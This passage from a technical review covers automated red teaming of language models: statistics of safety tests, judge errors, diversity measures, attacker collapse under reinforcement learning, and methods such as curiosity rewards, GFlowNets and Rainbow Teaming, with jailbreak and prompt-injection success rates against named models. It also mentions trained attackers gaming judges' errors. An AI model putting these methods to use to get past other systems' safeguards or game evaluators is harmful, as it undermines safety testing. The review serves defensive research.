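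Kaur accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety tests are nearly worthless. If 520 independent prompts draw no harmful reply, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. This helps rule out common failures but is almost useless for rare ones, because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Prompts built from shared templates carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction, under which 500 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, are equivalent to about 263 independent ones.

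This reply calculates what a clean result proves about one model, but it does not address the objection by Chouldechova and colleagues to mismatched comparisons. They had not called red teaming worthless either. They say it can prove that a failure exists without measuring how common it is.

Kaur adds a reason to distrust high success rates. Suppose a series of attacks breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the series instead breaks 85% of the acceptably safe models, the odds fall by only a third. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a developer can't judge from that rate alone how much a failed attack lowers the odds that a model is unsafe.

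### What judge errors do to a rate

Most attempts fail, so even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can report more false successes than true ones. If 20 of 1,000 attempts (2%) truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures, it adds 49 false successes, for a total of 67. The reported success rate is then 6.7%, and about 73% of the flagged attacks actually failed.

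In general, if the true rate is α, the judge reports

(share of successes caught) · α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) · (1 − α)

False alarms inflate the per-goal success rate more when each goal gets more attempts. If the errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts will flag at least one of 50 about 92% of the time. An attack that never works would then have a measured per-goal success rate of about 92%. Training an attacker on the judge's score rewards it for triggering these errors (reward hacking), but any attacker can trigger them by chance if it makes enough attempts.

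Two benchmarks measured both kinds of error against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge on 600 examples, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) checked a panel of judges tuned to miss as few hazardous replies as possible. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for each pair of error rates.

| Judge | Successes missed | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported rate if 2% succeed | Reported rate if 50% succeed |
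|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 10% | 5% | 6.7% | 47.5% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 23.6% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 39% |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 16.4% | 37.9% | 39% | 61% |

A single judge can thus overstate the success rate of weak attacks and understate that of strong ones. With the leaderboard's error rates, the change from overstating to understating comes at a true success rate of about 9%. MLCommons warns against reading its unsafe-reply rates as precise estimates and instead grades each system against a fixed reference. This removes some of the error, to the extent that the judges make the same mistakes on every system.

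A judge's error rates often differ between subjects and between models. The leaderboard's judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge is right about 80% of replies from both. It reports a success rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. They also cite a study in which Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, which gave an attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, which gave 64% and 36%.

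For some kinds of attack, scores differ even more between judges. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back. The method reached 96.0% of goals on average over three models and ranked first of eight when scored by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were, the method scored 2.7% and ranked last. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

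*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest human check of judges among these studies, with more than 6,000 labelled replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. Four widely used judges did little better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. But the labellers only saw replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance result therefore applies only to flagged replies, and the judges' accuracy across all replies would be higher.

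That weakness matters most for attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study. On one small model, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. They advise testers to collect several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. Voting among judges helped little, because on some goals almost all the judges were wrong.

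*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a similar result in a study of Best-of-N. One judge accepted 4.4% of replies as successes, a stricter one accepted 0.3% of the same replies, and only 0.12% were accepted by both. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the successes reported by the lenient judge were false. It wrongly accepted about 1.4% of replies to those requests, so 100 attempts would produce at least one false success about three-quarters of the time.

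Judges are more accurate when success leaves visible evidence. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, an attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out a specified action, not if it just reads or repeats the malicious text. People who inspected the agents' logs agreed with one judge in 94% of sampled cases and with the other in 98%. All the errors they found were failed attacks that a judge had counted as successes.

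### What the measures of variety miss

Perez and colleagues measured overlapping wording with self-BLEU, which builds on BLEU, a score for grading machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in reference texts. To get self-BLEU, a program scores each attack against the others and averages the results. In a harmless example, six of the seven words in "What would you cook for a friend?" also occur in "What would you cook for a stranger?", and so do five of the first question's six pairs of neighbouring words. "Which dish suits a guest?" means much the same as the first question but shares only the word "a" with it, so self-BLEU counts such a paraphrase as new.

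Scores from different studies are hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts single words and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means more variety. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averages over sequences of one to five words without subtracting, so a higher score means less variety. Measured overlap also tends to rise with the number of attacks, since each attack has more others to overlap with.

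Embedding distance compares the meaning of attacks using embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment. A program calculates the cosine distance between each pair of embeddings. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If two of three attacks are 0.1 apart and each is 0.7 from the third, the average distance is 0.5.

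The average distance between attacks doesn't show how they are grouped. For example, ten attacks might form two tight bunches of five, with distances of 0.05 within a bunch and 0.8 between bunches. The average over all 45 pairs is about 0.47. Ten attacks that were all 0.47 apart would have the same average, but a developer would learn ten things from them instead of two.

Counting clusters separates these cases. A program groups attacks that are closer together than a chosen cut-off distance, then counts the groups. With a cut-off of 0.1, it finds two groups among the bunched attacks and ten among the others. With a cut-off of 0.9, it would find one group in each set. The count is meaningful only if the cut-off is sensible, so a tester has to read some of the attacks before choosing it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) treats two attacks on the same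 goal as near-duplicates if their similarity is above 0.95, which corresponds to a distance below 0.05.

All three measures can overstate variety when one tactic is applied to many topics. An attacker might have the same fictional character make a hundred different requests. Because the requests cover topics such as poisons, fraud and malware, their embeddings lie far apart and may form many clusters. If the requests are long, the wording they share can have little effect on self-BLEU. The developer still has only one weakness to fix. For this reason, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks with varied embeddings may not vary in style or in the kind of risk.

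Comparing only attacks on the same goal removes the effect of topic. *PLAGUE* (2025) does this for successful attacks, and leaves out goals with fewer than two successes. Tava includes failed attacks as well and divides the trained attacker's average distance by the untrained attacker's:

retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

Here d_b is the average distance between attacks on goal b, and Σ sums these distances over all goals. A retention of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has been lost. Including failed attacks shows what the attacker is trying, but it also rewards varied attacks that don't work. Neither version can show that the attacker covers many goals, because the tester supplies the goals.

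Sorting successes into categories measures coverage more directly. *ASPIRE* (2026), a program that attacks AI agents with prompt injections, sorts confirmed successes by their consequence (such as stolen credentials), by the method of injection, and by where the attacker planted the text. Sorting in all three ways shows when an attacker causes many kinds of harm with only one injection method.

A count of categories doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread across them. Suppose that eight of ten successes steal credentials, one destroys data and one transfers money. The count is three, the same as for an even spread. The Gini-Simpson index, the chance that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories, is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34, compared with 0.67 for an even spread. Shannon entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of successes in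 category k, is 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories than the Gini-Simpson index, which responds mainly to the largest one.

Someone has to define the categories beforehand. Tava compares the embedding of each successful attack with those of seven short descriptions of tactics, assigns the attack to the closest match, and labels poor matches "Other". A wholly new tactic would be labelled either "Other", along with attacks that are merely odd, or as the most similar known tactic. Two quite different role-plays might also get the same label.

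Measures of variety describe only the attacks already found, so they don't show how much remains undiscovered. A low score might mean that the attacker keeps trying one idea, or that the target has only one weakness left. A high score might come from a thorough search of a small part of the possible attacks. Category coverage has the same limit, because a result such as "eight of ten categories" depends on a list that people wrote, and that list may omit the failures a developer most needs to know about.

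### What shared benchmarks settle

HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a common test set of 400 harmful requests and a classifier that judges whether an attack succeeded. Teams that use both have the same goals and the same definition of success. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares testing frameworks and lists 18 attack methods for HarmBench, all in text and limited to a single turn of conversation.

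Its makers also fixed the length of the target's replies, because they had found that measured success fell as replies grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this fall reflects errors by the judge that vary with length, since more text at the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. Fixing the length makes the conditions equal but doesn't correct those errors.

The shared judge's accuracy can still vary by target. In the human check for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench's classifier was least accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests (45%) and most accurate on those from a larger Gemma model (58%). The sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would have scored 50%.

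Methods given the same goals may still get different numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave every method the same 50 requests, but the ranking of DeepInception and rephrasing still depended on how many replies each could collect. A fair comparison also has to fix the number of replies, and even then the methods may use very different amounts of computation.

The size and range of the test set also limit the results. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with 400 prompts would detect the difference only about 19% of the time. Reliable detection would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur also compared HarmBench and AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful requests, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Most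 of the messages were ordinary use, so HarmBench may be closer to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

A model's score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models with a much larger set of 37 attack methods, some of which involve long conversations or several attacker models. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, one method succeeded in 1.5% of cases and another in 90.5%.

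## Why trained attackers repeat themselves, and what restores variety

An attacker trained only on a success score usually collapses, meaning its output narrows to a few near-identical attacks. The repeated questions about being invisible in Perez and colleagues' experiment were an early case. Collapse happens because an attacker earns the highest average score by repeating its best attack.

### What the objective rewards

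Suppose an attacker can write three attacks, A, B and C, which the judge scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it writes them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, its expected reward is

0.9 · p_A + 0.8 · p_B + 0.7 · p_C

The expected reward reaches its maximum of 0.9 when p_A is 1. Every time the attacker writes B instead of A, it loses 0.1, even if B exploits a different weakness. The developer would rather see all three attacks, and would see them if the attacker wrote each one with a probability proportional to its reward. The rewards add up to 2.4, so A would make up 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%, of the output. The expected reward would fall only to about 0.81.

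The KL penalty produces a rule between these two. If the starting model was equally likely to write each attack, the best attacker under the penalty writes each one with probability proportional to exp(R/β), where β is the weight of the penalty.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
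| KL penalty, β = 0.8 | 37.6% | 33.2% | 29.3% |
| In proportion to reward | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% |

A penalty of 0.8 looks ideal here only because all three attacks work. Suppose the starting model could also write 97 other prompts, each as likely as each of the three attacks, and all of them score 0. An attacker that samples in proportion to reward never writes these prompts, but under a penalty of 0.8 they make up 92% of the output. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 cuts them to less than 1%, but A then takes up two-thirds of the output again.

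Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off when they tested several penalty weights in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Heavier penalties gave more varied attacks but fewer successes, and no weight gave both variety and success. They add that collapse can occur even when other attacks would work equally well, because once training has found a few that work, it keeps reinforcing those.

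Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, show how collapse makes an attacker less useful to a tester. They trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. The attacker came to write almost identical prompts, which succeeded in 98% of attempts. When they sent its prompts to ten other models, 91% succeeded against one, a Mistral model, and none succeeded against the other nine.

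### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues add rewards for new attacks to the objective, which becomes

E[R(y) − λ_E · log π_θ(y) + λ_1 · B_words(y) + λ_2 · B_meaning(y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

B_words is the negative self-BLEU score of attack y against every earlier attack in training. B_meaning is the negative sum of y's cosine similarities to those attacks. Both fall when the attacker repeats itself. The entropy bonus, weighted by λ_E, gives a higher reward to attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

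Suppose a new attack earns a novelty bonus of up to 0.3. An attacker that has written A many times earns little more than 0.9 for it, while C, which it has never tried, earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. As the attacker repeats C, that bonus shrinks too, and it has to try other attacks. An entropy bonus alone does not have this effect, because an attacker can pick at random from the same ten attacks forever without trying an eleventh. In the experiments, the entropy bonus alone raised variety of meaning slightly and left self-BLEU unchanged. Combining it with both novelty rewards gave the most varied attacks.

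Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million weights, as the attacker and ran each experiment three times. When the target, also GPT-2, had to continue film reviews, novelty rewards increased variety at about the same success rate as ordinary reinforcement learning. They increased both variety and the success rate against two models trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks were harder to find against these models, so the attacker gained more from exploring.

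They also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained to avoid such replies. The four examples they print are weak evidence. In the example the classifier rated most toxic, at 94%, the target told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic for a language model. In another, rated 51%, it denied that college football was a real activity. Both replies are absurd, but a developer would hardly call them toxic.

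Novelty is easier to achieve than success against a well-defended target, so an attacker can end up producing varied prompts that all fail. This happened when Lee and colleagues ran the method on Gemma-2b-it and the same Llama 2 model. None of the 10,000 prompts for each target drew a reply that the judge scored above 0.2. Hong and colleagues had used a different classifier, which may explain the 196 earlier successes. They acknowledge that a tester has to tune the novelty weights, possibly for each model or task, to keep novelty from dominating the objective.

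### Treating harm as a threshold

Success and novelty compete as long as a more harmful reply earns more reward. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that a tester has little reason to prefer an attack scoring 0.96 to one scoring 0.83, because the score often measures the classifier's confidence and people might judge the lower-scoring reply more harmful. Their attacker therefore maximises novelty while keeping its average harm score at or above a chosen threshold. They treat fluency as a constraint too.

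With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can write C any number of times without a penalty. It can also write attacks that score below 0.7, because the condition applies to the average score. An attack scoring 0.5 is acceptable if another scores 0.9.

To train the attacker, Zhao and colleagues turn the condition into a reward term,

λ · (harm score − threshold)

and adjust λ as training proceeds. While the average is too low, λ rises and success counts for more. Once the average passes the threshold, λ falls and novelty counts for more. The curiosity method has fixed weights, and Zhao and colleagues report that its success rate dropped drastically against Llama models with stronger safety training.

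Zhao and colleagues also found a fault in how the curiosity method measures novelty of meaning. The method averages an attack's similarity to every attack in the history, so one more attack hardly changes the result. Suppose the history holds 1,000 attacks and the attacker finds an unusual one with a similarity of 0.2 to all of them. After the attacker has written it ten times, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.21, so the attacker can keep collecting almost the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues compare each attack only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With ten neighbours, the average similarity after ten repetitions would be 1, and the bonus would be gone.

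Zhao and colleagues report that their method produces more varied attacks than the curiosity method at several levels of success, and that it exploits the judge's errors less. The comparisons by Lee, Kwon, Beutel and their colleagues do not include Zhao's method, so the evidence for its advantage comes from its developers' own tests.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. For an attack y, training reduces the loss

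[log Z + log π_θ(y) − log R(y)]²

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks, or 2.4 if A, B and C are the only ones. The loss is zero when Z · π_θ(y) equals R(y). If the attacker writes A 90% of the time, Z · π_θ(A) is 2.16, far above A's reward of 0.9, so training makes A less likely. If it writes C 2% of the time, the product is 0.048, far below 0.7, so training makes C more likely.

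In practice, Z sums the scores of every prompt the attacker could write, and most of those prompts are useless. If 10,000 useless prompts each score 0.01, they add 100 to Z, and A, B and C together make up only 2.3% of the output. To counter this, Lee and colleagues in effect raise the judge's score to a power. With a power of 10, the useless prompts almost disappear, but A makes up 72% of the output and C only 6%. The exponent therefore brings back some of the narrowing that proportional sampling was meant to prevent. Lee and colleagues also multiply the reward by a power of the prompt's probability under the starting model, which discourages gibberish, but they found the two powers hard to balance.

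Their solution is to add a second stage of training, in which they collect the first-stage attacks that pass thresholds for harm and fluency, then train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. All the collected attacks count equally, so, as in DiveR-CT, scoring well above a threshold has no added benefit. Against Gemma-2b-it, the second stage raised the success rate per attempt from 12% to 85%. The same attacker's prompts succeeded in 23% to 77% of attempts on the ten other models, while the REINFORCE attacker's prompts had all failed on most of those models. A separate attacker, trained against Llama 2 7B, succeeded in 65% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

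Zhao and colleagues object that this method depends on 3,003 harmful prompts that people had already collected. Sampling in proportion to reward spreads the attacker's output over the kinds of attack it has already learned, but gives it no incentive to find new ones.

GFlowNets can also collapse. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the program has to learn an estimate of Z during training. If the estimate is too low, the attacker's prompts will tend to look less likely than they should be, and training will push their probabilities up, although the total cannot exceed 1. Kwon and colleagues report that poor estimates make training unstable and can leave the attacker with a narrow set of attacks. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares attacks in pairs:

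[log(π_θ(y₁)/π_θ(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z cancels out. A's reward is 9/7 of C's, so the attacker should write A about 1.29 times as often as C, whatever the other rewards are. The average loss over all pairs is zero only if every attack's probability is proportional to its reward. The program ignores pairs with similar rewards, since a small difference may come from chance variation in the target's replies. The method also uses the fluency filter described earlier to screen out gibberish.

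Kwon and colleagues tested it in 2026 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Each attacker made 1,024 attempts, and a program grouped successful attacks with similar meanings and counted each group as one distinct success. The table gives averages over three trials. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Rainbow Teaming is the evolutionary search by Samvelyan and colleagues, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that others had trained on different targets.

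| Attacker | Successful attempts | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3.0 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| GFlowNet, as in Lee and colleagues | 93.8% | 17.7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75.3 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 |

PPO's roughly 939 successes fell into three groups. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, but almost every one formed its own group. Stable-GFlowNet found the largest number of distinct attacks because it succeeded so often, although it averaged about seven successes per group.

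Much of the improvement over the older GFlowNet came from the fluency filter. In a separate test, the older training rule produced 14 distinct successful attacks when the reward included the starting model's probability and 67 when the filter replaced it. Switching to pairwise comparison raised the number to 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121. With no protection against gibberish, neither training rule produced any successful attacks.

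Stable-GFlowNet's advantage was smaller on models the attacker had not trained against. On Gemma3-4B, it found about 35 distinct successes, compared with 31 for both Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1, a difference well within the variation between trials.

Kwon and colleagues also trained copies of the target to refuse the attacks that each method had found. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a copy trained on the older GFlowNet's attacks, while the older method's attacks succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. For a developer, this comparison is more informative than a count of groups of similar attacks, which depends on the cut-off for similarity.

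### Separate goals and new styles

Beutel and colleagues create some of the variety before training starts, by giving the attacker thousands of different goals, each with its own rule-based reward. The attacker could still use the same trick for every goal. In one example, it used the same pattern to request satirical opinion pieces on two quite different subjects. They therefore train the attacker to write several attacks in a row on one goal, each in a new style.

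The attacker first receives a goal and an example attack. Its reward for the first attempt depends on success and on similarity to the example, which keeps attacks on different goals apart. The program then reports the result and asks for a different attack. From the second attempt on, a variety term replaces the similarity term:

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the sequence)

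All the attacks in a sequence share a goal, so their embeddings can be similar even when their tactics differ. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first representing the subject and the other two the style. Two attacks with embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so the variety term is only 0.1. Without the first number, their similarity is 0 and the variety term is 1. Real embeddings do not separate subject and style so neatly, so Beutel and colleagues use the embeddings of the example attacks to estimate which directions represent the subject, and remove those directions before comparing styles.

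Their main jailbreak experiment, from 2024, used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They trained each attacker three times on 5,000 goals taken from human-written attacks, then had it make ten successive attempts at each of 654 new goals. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier gave the reply a score above 0.5. Diversity is based on the average cosine similarity between attacks, and style diversity is the same measure with the subject removed. Higher numbers mean more variety, and ± shows the spread across the three training runs.

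| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity method | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Separate goals, single attacks | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Separate goals, successive attacks | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
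| Full method, with style reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Plain reinforcement learning almost always succeeded but hardly varied its attacks. The full method succeeded 17 percentage points less often and reached about half the diversity of one-shot prompting. Most of that gain in diversity came from separate goals, which raised it from 0.02 to 0.11 before Beutel and colleagues added successive attacks. The spread of 0.42 for the curiosity method suggests that at least one of its runs did far worse than the others, so its average of 0.69 is a poor guide to the result of a single run.

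These success rates count any harmful reply, even if it misses the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues judged replies by each goal's yes/no question, the rate was 0 for plain reinforcement learning, 0.01 for the curiosity method, 0.15 for separate goals with single attacks, and 0.03 for both versions with successive attacks. The full method missed its assigned goal in about 97% of attempts because the attacker mostly optimized for the moderation score instead. A developer testing whether GPT-4 Turbo would explain embezzlement would have learned little from most of these attacks.

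Attacks can also score higher for diversity and still look alike to a reader. Beutel and colleagues read samples of the curiosity method's attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye", although these attacks scored four times as high for diversity as those from plain reinforcement learning. The researchers did not have people rate the attacks systematically, so the table cannot show how much of the full method's higher score reflects variety that a reader would notice.

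The method met its assigned goals far more often on prompt injections. On new goals, one-shot prompting succeeded in 2% of attempts, with a diversity score of 0.23, and the full method succeeded in 35%, with a score of 0.20. Successive attacks without the style reward succeeded in 42% but varied less in style (0.50 ± 0.14, compared with 0.62 ± 0.06). The attackers had trained on instructions hidden in web pages and were tested with instructions hidden in the results of function calls, so these successes also carried over to a new setting.

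A tester who needs only one working jailbreak per goal gains nothing from the extra training. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the most effective of the ten attempts, plain reinforcement learning and the methods with successive attacks all reached a 100% success rate, as measured by the moderation score.

### When the target adapts as well

In these experiments, the target stayed the same while the attacker trained. A developer can also train the two in turn, so that the target learns to refuse each new batch of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that this reduced variety, although one might expect it to restore variety, since an attack that the target has learned to refuse earns no reward. Tava set out in 2026 to reproduce their result.

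Tava's attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice, and the target then trained once on the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no reward for variety. After each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests kept out of training, and Tava tried them on the original target.

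In all three runs, the spread of attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. The loss of variety came late. In two runs the attacks first became more varied, by as much as 66%, and no run had lost a quarter of its original spread before the tenth update.

Part of the loss may come from how it was measured. The attacks grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. The timing of the final test is another weakness. Tava decided to stop after seeing intermediate results that already showed a large loss, which can make the effect look more certain than it is.

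Hypothetical framings, such as stories and thought experiments, also grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. One run kept a more even mix of tactics, with none above 32%, but lost as much spread as the others. Its attacks must have become more alike within each tactic, which counting tactics would not show.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava asked whether the target's adaptation causes the narrowing, perhaps by leaving fewer attacks that still work. Tava ran three versions of the experiment once each, all starting from the same models. The table shows how much of the original spread remained.

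| Version | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Target adapts | 89% | 55% |
| Target stays fixed | 50% | 52% |
| Target adapts, attacker learns at half the rate | 99.5% | 70.5% |

The attacker lost variety even when the target never changed, so the loss does not require the target to adapt. Adaptation seems to have delayed the loss by about six updates, but the evidence for this is weak because each version was run only once. The first two versions already differed by 16 percentage points by the attacker's second update, even though their setups were identical until then.

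Tava traces the attacker's loss of variety to the steps between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next update. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in the full set were, so rewarding success alone favoured a narrower group from the start. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure.

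A small advantage in success rate can lead an attacker to use the same opening for most of its attacks. Late in the run with an adapting target, between 83% and 88% of attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings, the same gap as between A and B in the example. The attacker had largely given up alternatives that worked about half the time. Shared three-word sequences showed almost no change in variety, so a tester who measured only overlapping wording could have missed this repetition.

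This evidence shows only an association, because Tava did not measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. An attack may also succeed more often partly because the attacker has practised it. In the three earlier runs, tactics that were over-represented among successes tended only weakly and inconsistently to become more common in the next round. Tava concludes that changing the reward is the most promising way to prevent narrowing, but neither study tried a reward for variety, and neither trained the attacker against several targets at once, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

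## Using scores to guide a search without training an attacker

Scores can improve attacks without changing the attacker's weights. PAIR and TAP use scores this way but start over on each goal. Later programs store what they find on one goal, either in a collection of prompts or in a small separate model, and reuse it on others.

Attacks can lose variety even when the attacker is not trained. If a program kept the 100 highest-scoring prompts and altered only those, near-copies of the best one could soon fill the list.

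### A grid with one prompt per cell

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by making prompts compete only with others of the same kind. It uses a grid with ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The method is based on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall.

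One iteration goes as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, for example a role play about planning a crime. It also picks a destination cell, for example fraud with misspellings, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt for the new risk category, then for the new style.
3. The program discards the result if its wording overlaps too much with the original. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the target.
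4. A judge model compares the target's reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply gets the cell.

The judge compares replies instead of grading them one by one. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for this. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Also, once a prompt has the maximum grade, the program can't recognise a better one.

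In 2024, the search ran for 2,000 iterations against each of four small open models, with Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge. GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the final grid successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts left at the end, so they are not comparable with trained attackers' success rates, which count every attempt. The search did better than both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only reworked prompts within their own cells, so an attack that works for one kind of harm is a useful starting point for another.

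The program also chooses its own request in each category, which is easier than pursuing an assigned one. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the search on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful behaviours, with ten prompts for each behaviour and four replies to each prompt. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier counted only eight, covering seven behaviours. PAIR, using the same attacker model and 2,000 prompts, reached 11 behaviours by Llama Guard's count and one by the benchmark's. Its prompts also overlapped more in wording, with a self-BLEU of 0.74 compared with 0.51 for the search.

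### What the grid leaves out

A full grid is varied only in the ways its designers specified. Its cells can overlap, since a role play can contain misspellings, and small changes to one strong prompt can fill many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check for overlapping wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Much of the variety in wording therefore came from the check rather than the grid.

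The grid of risks and styles doesn't encourage the program to vary the language of a prompt or spread a request over several messages. The program also loses variety within a cell, because it keeps only one of two role plays about fraud even if they exploit different weaknesses. A tester can add a third dimension, but one with ten values would turn 100 cells into 1,000 for the program to fill. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the dimensions for each new use. To find trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, they used topic, question word and length. *RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps a ten-by-ten grid of harms and styles but stores a whole series of messages in each cell, because it looks for conversations that end in malicious code.

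The attacks were still useful for making a model safer. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 grids. The success rate of 300 prompts from three other grids then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. Testing on stored prompts, even ones the model had not seen, therefore greatly overstated how much safer it had become.

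How well the prompts worked on other models depended on which model the search had targeted. Prompts found against Llama 3-Instruct 8B succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral 7B and 66% on GPT-4o, counting the best of four replies. Prompts found against Mistral 7B succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. A developer who wants attacks that also work on other models should search against a well-defended model.

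### Ranking several candidates

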